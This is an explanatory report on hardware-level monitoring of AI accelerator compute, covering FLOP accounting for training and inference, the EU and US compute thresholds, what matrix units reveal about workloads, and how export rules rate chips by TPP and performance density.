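# Hardware-level monitoring of AI accelerator compute

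## What do AI chips do, and who wants to monitor them?

Hardware-level monitoring of AI compute means learning what someone is doing with an AI chip from the chip itself, or from instruments attached to it, rather than relying on what that person reports. These chips, called AI accelerators, are processors designed to run neural networks fast, such as Google's TPUs or the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres. "Compute" means the amount of calculation the chips perform, and sometimes the chips themselves. Laws in the European Union and several American states already impose duties on developers based on how much compute they used to build a model. So far, developers report that number themselves, and no government has an instrument for checking it.

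### The arithmetic

A neural network is mostly a long series of matrix multiplications. A language model receives text as a table of numbers with one row per token (a word or part of a word). The chip multiplies this table by a table of the network's weights, applies a simple function to each number in the result, and repeats both steps with the next layer's weights. After the last layer, the model has a probability for every possible next token. Accelerators now do most of this work in matrix units, circuits that only multiply and add matrices.

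Multiplying a matrix with rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) by one with columns (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3) takes 20 operations. The top-left entry of the result is 1×1 + 2×2 + 3×0 = 5, and the other three, found the same way, are 11, 14 and 23. Each of the four entries takes three multiplications and two additions. Engineers usually count one addition per multiplication, so they estimate that multiplying an m by k matrix by a k by n matrix takes about 2mkn operations, or 24 here. The exact number is mn(2k − 1), but the difference is negligible when k is in the thousands, as it is in a large model.

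One such addition or multiplication, on numbers that the computer stores in a form of scientific notation, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled, and FLOP/s to its speed. People often confuse the two. Even CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a careful comparison of AI laws from a Washington think tank, describes the FLOPs in those laws as operations "per second", although the laws set a total.

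### Training and inference

Inference means running a trained network on new input. The weights stay fixed, and the chip runs through the layers once, in what is called a forward pass. For each token, the chip does one multiplication and one addition per weight, so inference takes roughly 2 FLOP per weight per token.

Training sets the model's weights, and each training step has three parts. The chip first does a forward pass on some training data and measures how wrong the output was. In the backward pass, it goes through the layers in reverse to work out how a small change in each weight would have changed the error. Finally, it updates the weights, moving each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The update takes a few operations per weight regardless of how many tokens the step covered, so it is a very small share of the computation in a large run.

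The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, and the reason is visible in a single layer. Write the layer as Y = XW, where X is the m by k table of inputs and W the k by n table of weights. Going forward, the chip does one multiplication, at 2mkn FLOP. Going backward, it arrives at the layer with an m by n table G, which records how the error depends on each entry of Y, and it needs two products from it:

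- XᵀG, which gives the effect of each weight on the error. This is a k by m matrix times an m by n one, so it costs 2mkn.
- GWᵀ, which gives the effect of each input, for use in the layer before. This is an m by n matrix times an n by k one, and costs 2mkn again.

The backward pass therefore needs about two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass. The ratio is approximate because the first layer has no earlier layer to pass a gradient to, and a developer who freezes some of the weights can skip XᵀG for those. It matters for monitoring because it comes from the mathematics of training, not from a particular piece of software. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats it as a physical constraint on anyone trying to hide a training run, since the extra operations switch more transistors and use more energy. A later section covers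 the evidence on how far this helps a monitor tell training from inference in practice.

Together, the passes take about 6 FLOP per weight per training token. Training a network of 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 10^25 FLOP. (If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, only those weights count.) If one chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, it would need close to 800 years to do this, and ten thousand such chips would need about a month.

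### Why governments settled on compute

Compute appeals to regulators largely because training a large model takes thousands of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) draws on earlier policy papers for three properties that set compute apart from data, algorithms and finished models. It is detectable, because a big training run needs buildings full of machines that use a lot of power. It is excludable, because a government can use export controls and licences to keep advanced chips from particular buyers, whereas an algorithm can be sent by email. And it is quantifiable, because lawmakers can write a FLOP count into a statute.

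Pistillo and colleagues base their case for compute thresholds on the fact that models generally become more capable as developers train them with more compute. They add that a developer can estimate a run's compute before training begins, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. Because a run near the frontier costs millions of dollars, they also argue that a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies. They want a threshold to trigger a closer look, not to serve as a measure of danger.

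Pistillo and colleagues also list among compute's advantages that it can be verified after training. A developer can reconstruct how much compute it used fairly well from its own logs, but this is much harder for an outsider without them, and current laws do little to help.

### The thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first threshold, requiring developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the US federal government. It also set a threshold for computing clusters, which Ansari gives as 10^20 operations per second together with networking above 100 gigabits per second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. A further order in June 2026 created a way for companies to give the government access to models before release, but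 CSIS describes it as voluntary.

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, which is still in force. A model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and its provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the version on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated on 27 July, keeps the figure. The Commission has been able to fine providers of such models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

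Providers count their own compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a provider estimate its compute from its GPU usage, from the model's architecture or by any other method, provided that in its own best judgement the estimate is within 30%. This margin is generous near the threshold, since a company could in good faith report 8 × 10^24, which is below it, when the true figure was 10.4 × 10^24, which is above it.

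The guidelines also show that "training compute" in law can differ from the total computation chips perform during training. If a developer has a model generate 100 samples of private synthetic data and keeps the best 10, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, although generating text is inference. It does not count testing a finished model, failed experiments that produced only lessons for the researchers, or calculations that the chip repeats to save memory. Even with a perfect meter on every chip, someone would still have to sort the operations by what they were for to get the legal number.

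California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Their developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and those with revenue over $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. The transparency report must include details such as the languages the model supports, but not the compute used to train it. Each developer decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold and need not publish the figure it relied on.

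New York also uses a 10^26 FLOP threshold, and by October 2026 Illinois had become the third state with a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). By CSIS's count, the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These are outside estimates and probably miss models whose developers have disclosed too little for an estimate.

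Sources disagree about how much checking SB 53 allows. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a law that trusts companies to manage and disclose risks while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI's argument seems stronger where compute is concerned. Ansari found that neither the EU, the United States nor Britain had an independent technical means of confirming a reported figure or finding a run that a developer had failed to report. The European Commission's legal powers to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines give companies a reason to be truthful, but they do not measure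 compute.

California may act first on independent verification. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, with the first due by January 2027, and reviewers must consider whether parties other than the developer could verify that the law covers a model. In September 2026 the governor also asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification and embedded auditors (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

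### Who would monitor whom

Four kinds of monitor come up in the proposals, and they start from very different positions.

The cloud provider, which rents out chips by the hour, is closest to the machines. It already records which chips a customer uses, for how long, how they are networked and how much power they draw, because it needs most of this for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable today, but they cover only the provider's own customers and leave out companies that run their own data centres.

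A regulator wants to know whether a company's declared figures are true. It has legal powers over the company but currently has no monitoring equipment on site. The chip maker has no authority over its customers, but it is best placed to build in a function that reports on or restricts a chip's use. Researchers call such a function a hardware-enabled mechanism. The chip maker's interest comes mostly from American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 but do not themselves provide a way to trace a chip after it is sold.

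The fourth monitor, the treaty inspector, does not exist yet. Several authors have proposed international agreements on advanced AI, with inspections loosely modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. An inspector would have the hardest job of the four, because it might be inspecting a rival state with skilled engineers and a strong motive to cheat. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and concluded that the ones a treaty would most need are the least developed.

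What a monitor can learn depends just as much on who is being monitored. Rahman and Tajdari distinguish two recurring cases. In one, a tenant rents time on someone else's chips. The tenant controls the programs it runs, but not the host machine's operating system, the software that divides the machine among customers, or the hardware. It cannot alter the host's readings, but it can try to disguise a training job or split the job among several providers so that each sees only a piece below the reporting threshold.

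The owner of an AI chip can interfere with its readings because it runs all the software and keeps the chip in its own building. For their monitoring method to work against an owner, Rahman and Tajdari have to assume hardware that prevents the owner from switching off the readings, tampering with them or sending the monitor false ones. They don't need this assumption for a tenant, because the cloud provider controls the host. A cloud provider can monitor its tenants, but to a regulator it is also an owner whose own reports need checking. The largest AI developers own or control many of their machines, so a scheme that works only on tenants would miss some of the runs that regulators care about most.

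The literature often calls the party whose computing is at issue the prover, and the party checking it the verifier.

### Four claims to check

The claims a prover might make about its chips fall under four heads.

**Quantity.** "This training run used less than 10^26 FLOP." This is the claim on which the thresholds depend.

**Purpose.** An operator may claim that its chips are serving users, not training a model. Some proposed treaties would restrict large training runs but not inference, so this would be the most important claim to verify under them.

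**Location.** "The chips we bought are still in the country we declared." Export controls depend on this one.

Monitoring might be used to check a claim that one group of chips has no fast link to another. When many chips train one model, they must keep exchanging results, so network speed helps determine how large a training run they can support. The 2023 US executive order on AI set a networking threshold for computing clusters for much the same reason.

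The four are hard to check separately. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a register of chips and their locations is of little use to a regulator who doesn't also know what the chips are doing. Similarly, a verifier with an exact count of the operations in one data centre cannot tell how much compute went into a model if the developer has a second data centre the verifier doesn't know about.

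## What did matrix units change about what a chip reveals?

Until 2017, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs did all their arithmetic in general-purpose cores, which run whatever instructions a program contains. Most of a neural network's arithmetic now goes through matrix units. This makes it easier to check how much computation a chip did, because nearly all the operations that matter pass through one kind of circuit in large blocks. It helps much less in determining what the computation was for, because training, inference and some scientific simulations all use that circuit for the same kind of work.

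### Two ways to multiply matrices

A general-purpose core does a matrix multiplication in small steps. For each step, the chip fetches and decodes an instruction, reads three numbers a, b and c from registers (small stores of data beside the core), computes a × b + c, and writes the result back. A GPU saves some of the fetching and decoding by applying each instruction to 32 sets of numbers at once. Each set belongs to a thread, and Nvidia calls a group of 32 threads a warp. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that each core still does only one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle.

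A matrix unit takes in whole blocks of numbers and does all the necessary multiplications and additions without further instructions. Google's first TPU, which the company began using in 2015, does this with a systolic array, a 256 by 256 grid of cells that each hold one weight. On every clock tick, each cell multiplies the input arriving from the left by its weight, adds the product to the running total from the cell above, and passes the input to the right and the new total down.

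The small multiplication from the previous section, with rows (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) and columns (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3), would need a grid three cells high and two wide. The left-hand cells hold the weights 1, 2 and 0, and the right-hand cells hold 0, 1 and 3. The inputs enter staggered, each row of the grid starting one tick after the row above:

- On tick 1, the input 1 enters the top left cell, which sends 1 × 1 = 1 downwards.
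- On tick 2, the input 2 enters the cell below, which adds 2 × 2 and sends down 5.
- On tick 3, the input 3 enters the bottom cell, which adds 3 × 0, and the finished 5 leaves the grid.

The right-hand column does the same with its own weights one tick later and produces 11. The inputs 4, 5 and 6 follow one tick behind 1, 2 and 3, and give 14 and 23. The chip reads each input from memory once but uses it in every column. When its full grid is busy, the TPU does 65,536 multiplications and as many additions each tick.

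Nvidia instead put many small matrix units, called tensor cores, alongside the general-purpose cores, starting with its Volta chips in 2017. Each Volta tensor core multiplied two 4 by 4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and added a third. Del Sozzo and colleagues count this as 64 multiply-adds per clock cycle, compared with one for a general-purpose core. Later generations accept larger matrices and more number formats. The Hopper-generation H100 has 528 tensor cores and 16,896 general-purpose cores for 32-bit arithmetic, according to Nvidia (2022). Blackwell followed in 2024. Nvidia describes its successor, Rubin, as in full production. Rubin has 896 tensor cores, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*.

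### Why designers made the change

Chipmakers added matrix units mainly to save energy. In a general-purpose core, most of the energy goes to handling the instruction and moving numbers around, and only a small part goes to the multiplication itself. Suppose, for illustration, that a multiply-add uses 1 unit of energy and everything around it uses 20. Doing 64 of them separately uses 64 × 21 = 1,344 units. If one instruction covers all 64 and still uses 20 units to handle, the total is 64 + 20 = 84 units.

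The overhead grows with the size of the instruction, because a larger instruction needs more data, but it grows more slowly than the arithmetic. Multiplying two n by n matrices takes n³ multiply-adds but only 2n² input numbers. At n = 4, a matrix instruction reads 32 numbers, while 64 separate multiply-adds would read 128 (not counting the running totals). At n = 16, it reads one-sixteenth as many as separate multiply-adds would. Designers have kept working to reduce this overhead, and Nvidia says Hopper's tensor cores use up to 30% less power to deliver their inputs.

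Designers also had fewer alternatives. For decades, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so each generation of chips could have more and faster transistors without getting hotter. This mostly ended in the mid-2000s. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe specialised hardware as a way to keep performance rising, at least for a time, and note that GPUs' gains have still generally come with higher prices and power use. AI has had most of the benefit. They find that 16-bit throughput in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while throughput for the 64-bit arithmetic that many scientists rely on took between 2.05 and 3.79 years to double.

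### What software still decides

Only the arithmetic inside an AI chip's matrix unit is fixed, so a monitor can't tell what the chip is running from the hardware alone. On a GPU, software still determines which numbers go into the unit, in what format and order, and what happens to the results. General-purpose cores do much of this work. Nvidia says their typical jobs include preparing data for the tensor cores and processing the output. A programmer can also leave the tensor cores idle and do the whole calculation on the general-purpose cores.

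Nvidia's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 9.0*, the manual for the company's low-level GPU programming language, describes a matrix instruction for Blackwell GPUs that comes with a 32-bit code called a descriptor. The descriptor sets the height and width of the result, the formats of the inputs and output, and whether to negate or transpose an input. Other values specify where the data is in memory. None of these fields identifies a model, layer, dataset or user, and the matrix unit doesn't need that information to multiply matrices.

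### How many operations one instruction does

By the rule from the previous section, a matrix instruction does 2mkn operations, where m, k and n are its dimensions. Nvidia writes the dimensions in the order m × n × k. An ordinary multiply-add instruction does two operations in each of 32 threads, or 64 in all.

| Instruction | Threads that issue it | Size | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multiply-add | 32 | one per thread | 64 |
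| Matrix multiply by one warp | 32 | 16 × 8 × 16 | 4,096 |
| Largest 16-bit instruction on Hopper | 128 | 64 × 256 × 16 | 524,288 |
| Largest 16-bit instruction on Blackwell | 1 | 256 × 256 × 16 | 2,097,152 |

One Hopper instruction can therefore do as much arithmetic as 8,192 ordinary ones. For a layer with 8,192 inputs, 8,192 outputs and a batch of 4,096 tokens, the forward pass multiplies a 4,096 by 8,192 matrix by an 8,192 by 8,192 one. Software splits the multiplication into tiles that fit the instruction, with 4,096 / 64 = 64 tiles down, 8,192 / 256 = 32 across, and 8,192 / 16 = 512 steps along the shared dimension. The layer takes 64 × 32 × 512 = 1,048,576 of these instructions for about 5.5 × 10^11 FLOP, compared with 8.6 billion ordinary multiply-add instructions.

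Matrix instructions vary in size, so counting them is not quite the same as counting operations. On Hopper, the width of the 16-bit instruction can be any multiple of 8 from 8 to 256, so two instructions of the same type can differ 32-fold in FLOP. On Blackwell, the dimensions are in the descriptor, which the program can compute as it runs. Someone who reads the program in advance may therefore not be able to tell how large each multiplication will be, and a meter would have to read the descriptor as well as count instructions. Hopper's large instruction also needs four warps acting together, so a counter that went up once per warp would record four events for a single multiplication.

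When a matrix doesn't fill its tile, software commonly pads it with zeros, and the matrix unit multiplies those as well. The chip then performs more operations than the model needs. A later section covers this difference and the counters that chips already have.

The instructions also change from one generation to the next. Nvidia explains in a reply on its developer forum, in the thread *Implement all supported matrix shapes for wmma::bmma_sync*, that Hopper and Blackwell each introduced a new way to program the tensor cores and that future designs will keep evolving. Anyone building a meter would have to revise it for each generation, but the list of instructions to cover would stay short.

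### How far matrix units outrun the rest of the chip

The H100's general-purpose cores can do 67 teraFLOP/s (67 × 10^12 FLOP per second) in 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's product page lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s for the tensor cores in 16-bit arithmetic, but this assumes sparsity, a technique that doubles the nominal rate. Without sparsity, the dense rate is about 989 teraFLOP/s, or 15 times the general-purpose rate. The ratio was 16 for the A100, the H100's predecessor. It is 31 for Rubin, which Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet lists at 130 teraFLOP/s for the general-purpose cores and 4,000 for the tensor cores at 16 bits.

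| Peak dense rate, teraFLOP/s | A100 | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose cores, 32-bit | 19.5 | 67 | 130 |
| Matrix units, 16-bit | 312 | 989 | 4,000 |
| Matrix units, 8-bit floating point | – | 1,979 | 17,500 |
| Matrix units, 4-bit floating point | – | – | 35,000 |

These ratios compare different levels of precision, which makes the gap look larger. The H100's general-purpose cores can also work in 16 bits. Nvidia's preliminary launch figures list them at about 120 teraFLOP/s and the tensor cores at 1,000, a ratio of around 8 at the same precision.

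Developers have a strong reason to keep the arithmetic in the matrix units. If a tenth of a model's operations ran in 32-bit arithmetic on an H100's general-purpose cores, that tenth would take longer than the other nine tenths on its matrix units, called tensor cores, assuming both kinds of core ran at peak speed.

### What became easier to see

Matrix multiplications make up more than 90% of the floating-point operations in large language models, according to workload studies cited in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026). The paper adds that general-purpose cores contribute very little to the total. A monitor that measures the quantity of compute can therefore focus on matrix units and a few types of instruction. On older GPUs, the same arithmetic ran as ordinary additions and multiplications that any other program might also have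 used.

Matrix units also reduced the number of events to count. At its peak dense rate, an H100 would execute about 1.9 billion of its largest 16-bit instructions per second. The same arithmetic would take 15 trillion ordinary multiply-add instructions, far more than the chip could execute in a second.

If a monitor counts only the matrix units' operations, an operator could avoid the count by training on the general-purpose cores, but at 16 bits this would be about eight times slower on an H100. The previous section's example, a month of training on ten thousand chips, would take eight months if the chips reached the same fraction of their peak speed. The operator could instead run both kinds of core at once and hide only the general-purpose share. At peak rates, this share is 120 out of 1,120 teraFLOP/s, so the monitor would miss about a tenth of the operations. In practice it would probably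 miss less, because the general-purpose cores have to spend some of their time feeding the matrix units. An error of a tenth is well within the 30% margin that the European Commission allows companies in their own estimates.

The share of a chip's work that consists of matrix multiply-adds is also a rough sign of what kind of program is running. Some heavy workloads barely use the matrix units. One example is matching gene sequences, for which Nvidia built a separate set of instructions into the H100. If a data centre's operator said its chips were matching gene sequences but the matrix units were busy all day, an inspector would have good reason to question the claim. This is much weaker than recognising training, but it can rule out some false explanations.

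### What stayed hidden

The layer with 8,192 inputs and outputs also shows why the instructions sent to the matrix units don't reveal whether a chip is training a model or serving users. Its forward pass took 1,048,576 of the largest Hopper instructions. With the same tile size, each of the two matrix products in the backward pass also takes 1,048,576 instructions of the same type. A training step therefore sends the matrix units three times as many instructions as a forward pass, but serving three times as many tokens to users produces the same count.

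Transposition is a possible but unreliable sign of training. Both products in the backward pass use a matrix with its rows and columns swapped, and the Hopper and Blackwell instructions have a setting for this. But a program can store the matrix in swapped form beforehand and leave the setting off. Inference also uses transposed matrices in attention, the step where a language model compares tokens with one another.

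Scientific computing makes the problem worse because simulations that solve large systems of equations also spend much of their time multiplying matrices. Nvidia advertises tensor cores for both AI and scientific work. The H100's tensor cores have a 64-bit mode that runs at 67 teraFLOP/s, double the rate of its general-purpose cores at that precision. AI developers have little use for so much precision, so heavy 64-bit use would suggest a simulation, though this sign is less reliable on newer chips.

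To learn what the chip is computing, a monitor has to look at the order of instructions, memory traffic, and communication between chips, rather than the multiplication itself. A later section covers whether these are enough to tell training from inference.

### Complications in the count

**Number formats.** A 16-bit floating-point number allows more precision and range than an 8-bit one but takes twice the memory. In one of the H100's two 8-bit formats, a number has one bit for its sign, four for its exponent and three for its digits. Nvidia says the chip's 8-bit arithmetic has double the throughput of its 16-bit arithmetic. Ten thousand Rubin chips running at peak speed would need about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations at 16 bits, but only a little over three days at 4 bits. The EU and California thresholds count 16-bit and 4-bit operations equally, although export controls adjust for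 precision, as the next section explains.

A meter would therefore need to record the format along with the number of operations. It couldn't assume one format for a whole run, because software for the H100 can switch between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic from layer to layer. Estimating the total from a chip's hours of use would also require knowing the exact chip model. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* shows 8-bit integer throughput falling by more than 90% between two versions of Blackwell, while 4-bit throughput rose by half. Differences in format also make trends over time harder to measure. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise a popular measure of GPU progress for mixing formats from 16 bits down to 4, which gives an estimate nearly double their own.

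Training and inference both commonly use 8-bit and 16-bit formats. Four-bit arithmetic seems more established in inference than in training. Nvidia advertises a 4-bit training rate for Rubin in its June 2026 datasheet, but it uses 8 bits in its projections for training GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 on the chip and 4 bits in its projection for running Llama 2.

**Structured sparsity.** Many of the weights in a trained network are close to zero, and a developer can often set some of them to exactly zero without much harm. Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to exploit this when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. The chip stores only the other two, with a short code for their positions, and picks out the matching inputs. A sparse 16-bit instruction on Hopper can cover a nominal 64 × 256 × 32 multiplication, or 1,048,576 FLOP, while performing only half of the operations.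 Anyone counting FLOP therefore has to decide whether to include the skipped operations. The H100's advertised rate includes them, which makes it twice the dense rate.

Chips with hardware support for sparsity have been sold for years, but the feature is less of a problem for training thresholds than the advertised rates suggest. Pruning weights to a fixed pattern is simpler after training, and Nvidia quotes dense rates for training on Rubin and a sparse rate only for inference. Even for inference, the sparse rate is less than twice the dense rate, at 50,000 teraFLOP/s against 35,000 at 4 bits.

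**Emulated precision.** A unit that handles only short numbers can still multiply long ones by splitting them into shorter pieces, much as a person multiplies 12 by 34 using single digits. The four products 1 × 3, 1 × 4, 2 × 3 and 2 × 4, each shifted into place, add up to 300 + 40 + 60 + 8 = 408. A matrix unit can do the same with whole matrices, performing several low-precision multiplications for each high-precision one a scientist requests.

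Emulation is worthwhile on Nvidia's Rubin because it is faster. The chip's general-purpose cores reach 33 teraFLOP/s at 64 bits, while Nvidia lists 200 for matrix multiplication emulated on the tensor cores. At 32 bits, the figures are 130 and 400. A counter on the matrix units would record many more operations than the scientific program requested. If the 32-bit emulation runs on 16-bit arithmetic, the published rates allow about ten operations in place of each one requested. The simulation would also look more like AI, since it would no longer show the 64-bit arithmetic that might have distinguished it. Rubin is in full production, so emulation is available in practice, but the peak rates in a datasheet don't show how many scientists use it.

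If every weight in a network is −1, 0 or 1, the chip can replace each multiplication with an addition or subtraction, or skip it. A monitor that tracked only multiply-adds might miss this work. Microsoft researchers have trained small language models of this kind, called BitNet, but no leading developer has reported training a frontier model this way. The method saves more computation in inference than in training. During training, the developer keeps a more precise copy of each weight so that small corrections can add up, and usually runs ordinary matrix multiplications on the GPU.

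Such methods pose little threat to a count of training operations for now. An operator who moved the additions to general-purpose cores would lose the speed of the matrix units, and on Rubin those cores run at 1/31 of the 16-bit matrix rate. It may be more efficient to keep using the matrix units, even with very simple weights. Hopper's matrix instructions already include a one-bit format, according to Nvidia's manual, so a monitor that covered every format would still detect that work.

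## What can be established about a chip without watching it run?

A chip's maker publishes its peak speed in each number format, its memory bandwidth (how fast it can read and write its memory) and its interconnect bandwidth (how fast it can exchange data with other chips). A laboratory can open the package and measure the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. It can also run a benchmark. For example, multiplying two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP, so an H100 at its peak 16-bit rate should finish in 1.1 milliseconds. American export controls set legal limits on several of these properties.

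### How export law rates a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-adds, in trillions per second, and the bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. Each multiply-add counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the peak rate in teraFLOP/s. This must be the dense rate, without the doubling for sparsity. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts.

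Each of the H100's 528 matrix units can do 512 multiply-adds on 16-bit numbers per clock tick, at up to 1.83 billion ticks per second. That makes about 495 trillion multiply-adds per second, or 989 teraFLOP/s, since each multiply-add counts as two operations. Multiplying 989 by the bit length, 16, gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. The main legal threshold is 4,800, which the older A100 only just exceeds, at 312 × 16 = 4,992.

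Using the H100's 8-bit rate gives almost the same answer, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, because the chip works twice as fast on numbers half as long. The small difference comes from rounding. The formula therefore counts one 16-bit operation as equal to two 8-bit ones, an adjustment that the training thresholds lack.

On newer chips, the TPP depends more on the number format. Nvidia's published rates for Rubin give a TPP of 64,000 at 16 bits but 140,000 at both 8 and 4 bits. Its legal rating is therefore about nine times the H100's, although it is only about four times as fast at 16 bits. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates a TPP of 36,000 for Blackwell's B200 and 54,000 for the later B300 of the same generation. The B300's TPP is higher because its 4-bit arithmetic is faster, but a regulator who knew only the TPP would not know that its 8-bit integer arithmetic is much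 slower.

### How Nvidia designed around the limits

The first rule, in October 2022, restricted a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and an interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), so a designer could avoid the restriction by reducing either one. Nvidia kept the TPP and reduced the interconnect bandwidth to produce the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the silicon in these chips as basically identical to that of the A100 and H100, though the H800 also lost some 64-bit performance.

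Slower links matter most when many chips train one model together, and even then engineers can recover part of the lost performance. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained a model on a few thousand H800s, using software that made better use of their limited bandwidth.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test, which brought both chips under control, and added performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) explains the aim as stopping buyers from combining many smaller chips to match a restricted one. For data-centre chips, the thresholds work out as follows:

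| TPP | Performance density at which controls apply |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| below 1,600 | none |

The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19. If a manufacturer cut the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, and the 2022 rule would not have covered it however fast its links were. But each chip would still have a density of about 19, so the 2023 rule covers it. The manufacturer would have to cut the design into ten pieces to get the TPP of each below 1,600, and the ten would then have to be made to work together as well as one chip.

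Nvidia's next export chip, the H20, is just below the new limits of 2,400 for TPP and 3.2 for density. The performance gaps that Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate imply a TPP of about 2,370, which gives a density of about 2.9 if the H20's die is the same size as the H100's. A faster chip would have been impractical, because at a TPP of 2,400 a chip needs a die of more than 1,500 square millimetres to stay below a density of 1.6. The H100's die is already close to the largest that a factory can print in one piece.

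Most of the silicon in a chip like this adds nothing to its arithmetic speed, but the 2023 thresholds put no limit on its memory, which matters a great deal for running language models. A model with 100 billion 8-bit weights takes up 100 gigabytes, all of which the chip must read to generate one token for one user. On a chip with the H100's 8-bit speed and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s, the reading takes about 15 milliseconds and the arithmetic about 0.1 milliseconds. Serving many users at once lets the chip use each weight several times per reading, but memory often still limits the speed. An exporter could therefore give up a lot of TPP and still sell a useful chip for inference.

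In December 2024, BIS extended its hardware controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in most data-centre GPUs. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* notes that the controls had until then concentrated on processors. The new rule covered HBM that delivers more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre, which generally permits the older HBM2 standard and restricts its successors. The limit applies only to memory sold separately, not to stacks already packaged with a processor. Memory bandwidth became a criterion for finished GPUs in April 2025, when Nvidia disclosed that it would need a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip matching its memory or interconnect bandwidth.

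### The rules in late 2026

The United States has since loosened its restrictions on some finished chips. In December 2025 it agreed to let approved customers buy the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, in return for 25% of the sales. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that this cut the TPP gap between the best GPU available in America and the best one Nvidia could export from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The gap was also 3.54 times under the 2022 rule, presumably because the H800 kept the H100's arithmetic performance. Rubin has since widened the gap again.

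The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, put the new policy into regulation. Officials review case by case any application to export a chip from the United States to China or Macau if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Above either limit, they start from a presumption of refusal. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies for case-by-case review, with a TPP of 20,919 by National Law Review's estimate.

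TPP normally comes from the manufacturer's own performance claims, but this rule also requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the country. The laboratory chooses the sample, cannot have a financial interest in the sale, and confirms the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity.

Such a test is better at catching overstated performance than understated performance. A chip that finishes a benchmark in 1.1 milliseconds can certainly work that fast, but if it takes five, the hardware may be slow or its firmware may be holding it back. An exporter trying to stay below a limit has reason to understate a chip's speed, so the laboratory would need to know whether the buyer could restore the full speed. The rule helps somewhat because it covers only models already on sale in the United States, and applicants must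 explain any change in specifications since launch. A laboratory can therefore compare the export version with one from an American customer.

The newest rule addresses a different gap, which let Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips rent them in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to have a licence to supply a foreign data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no change to the TPP and density thresholds for individual chips.

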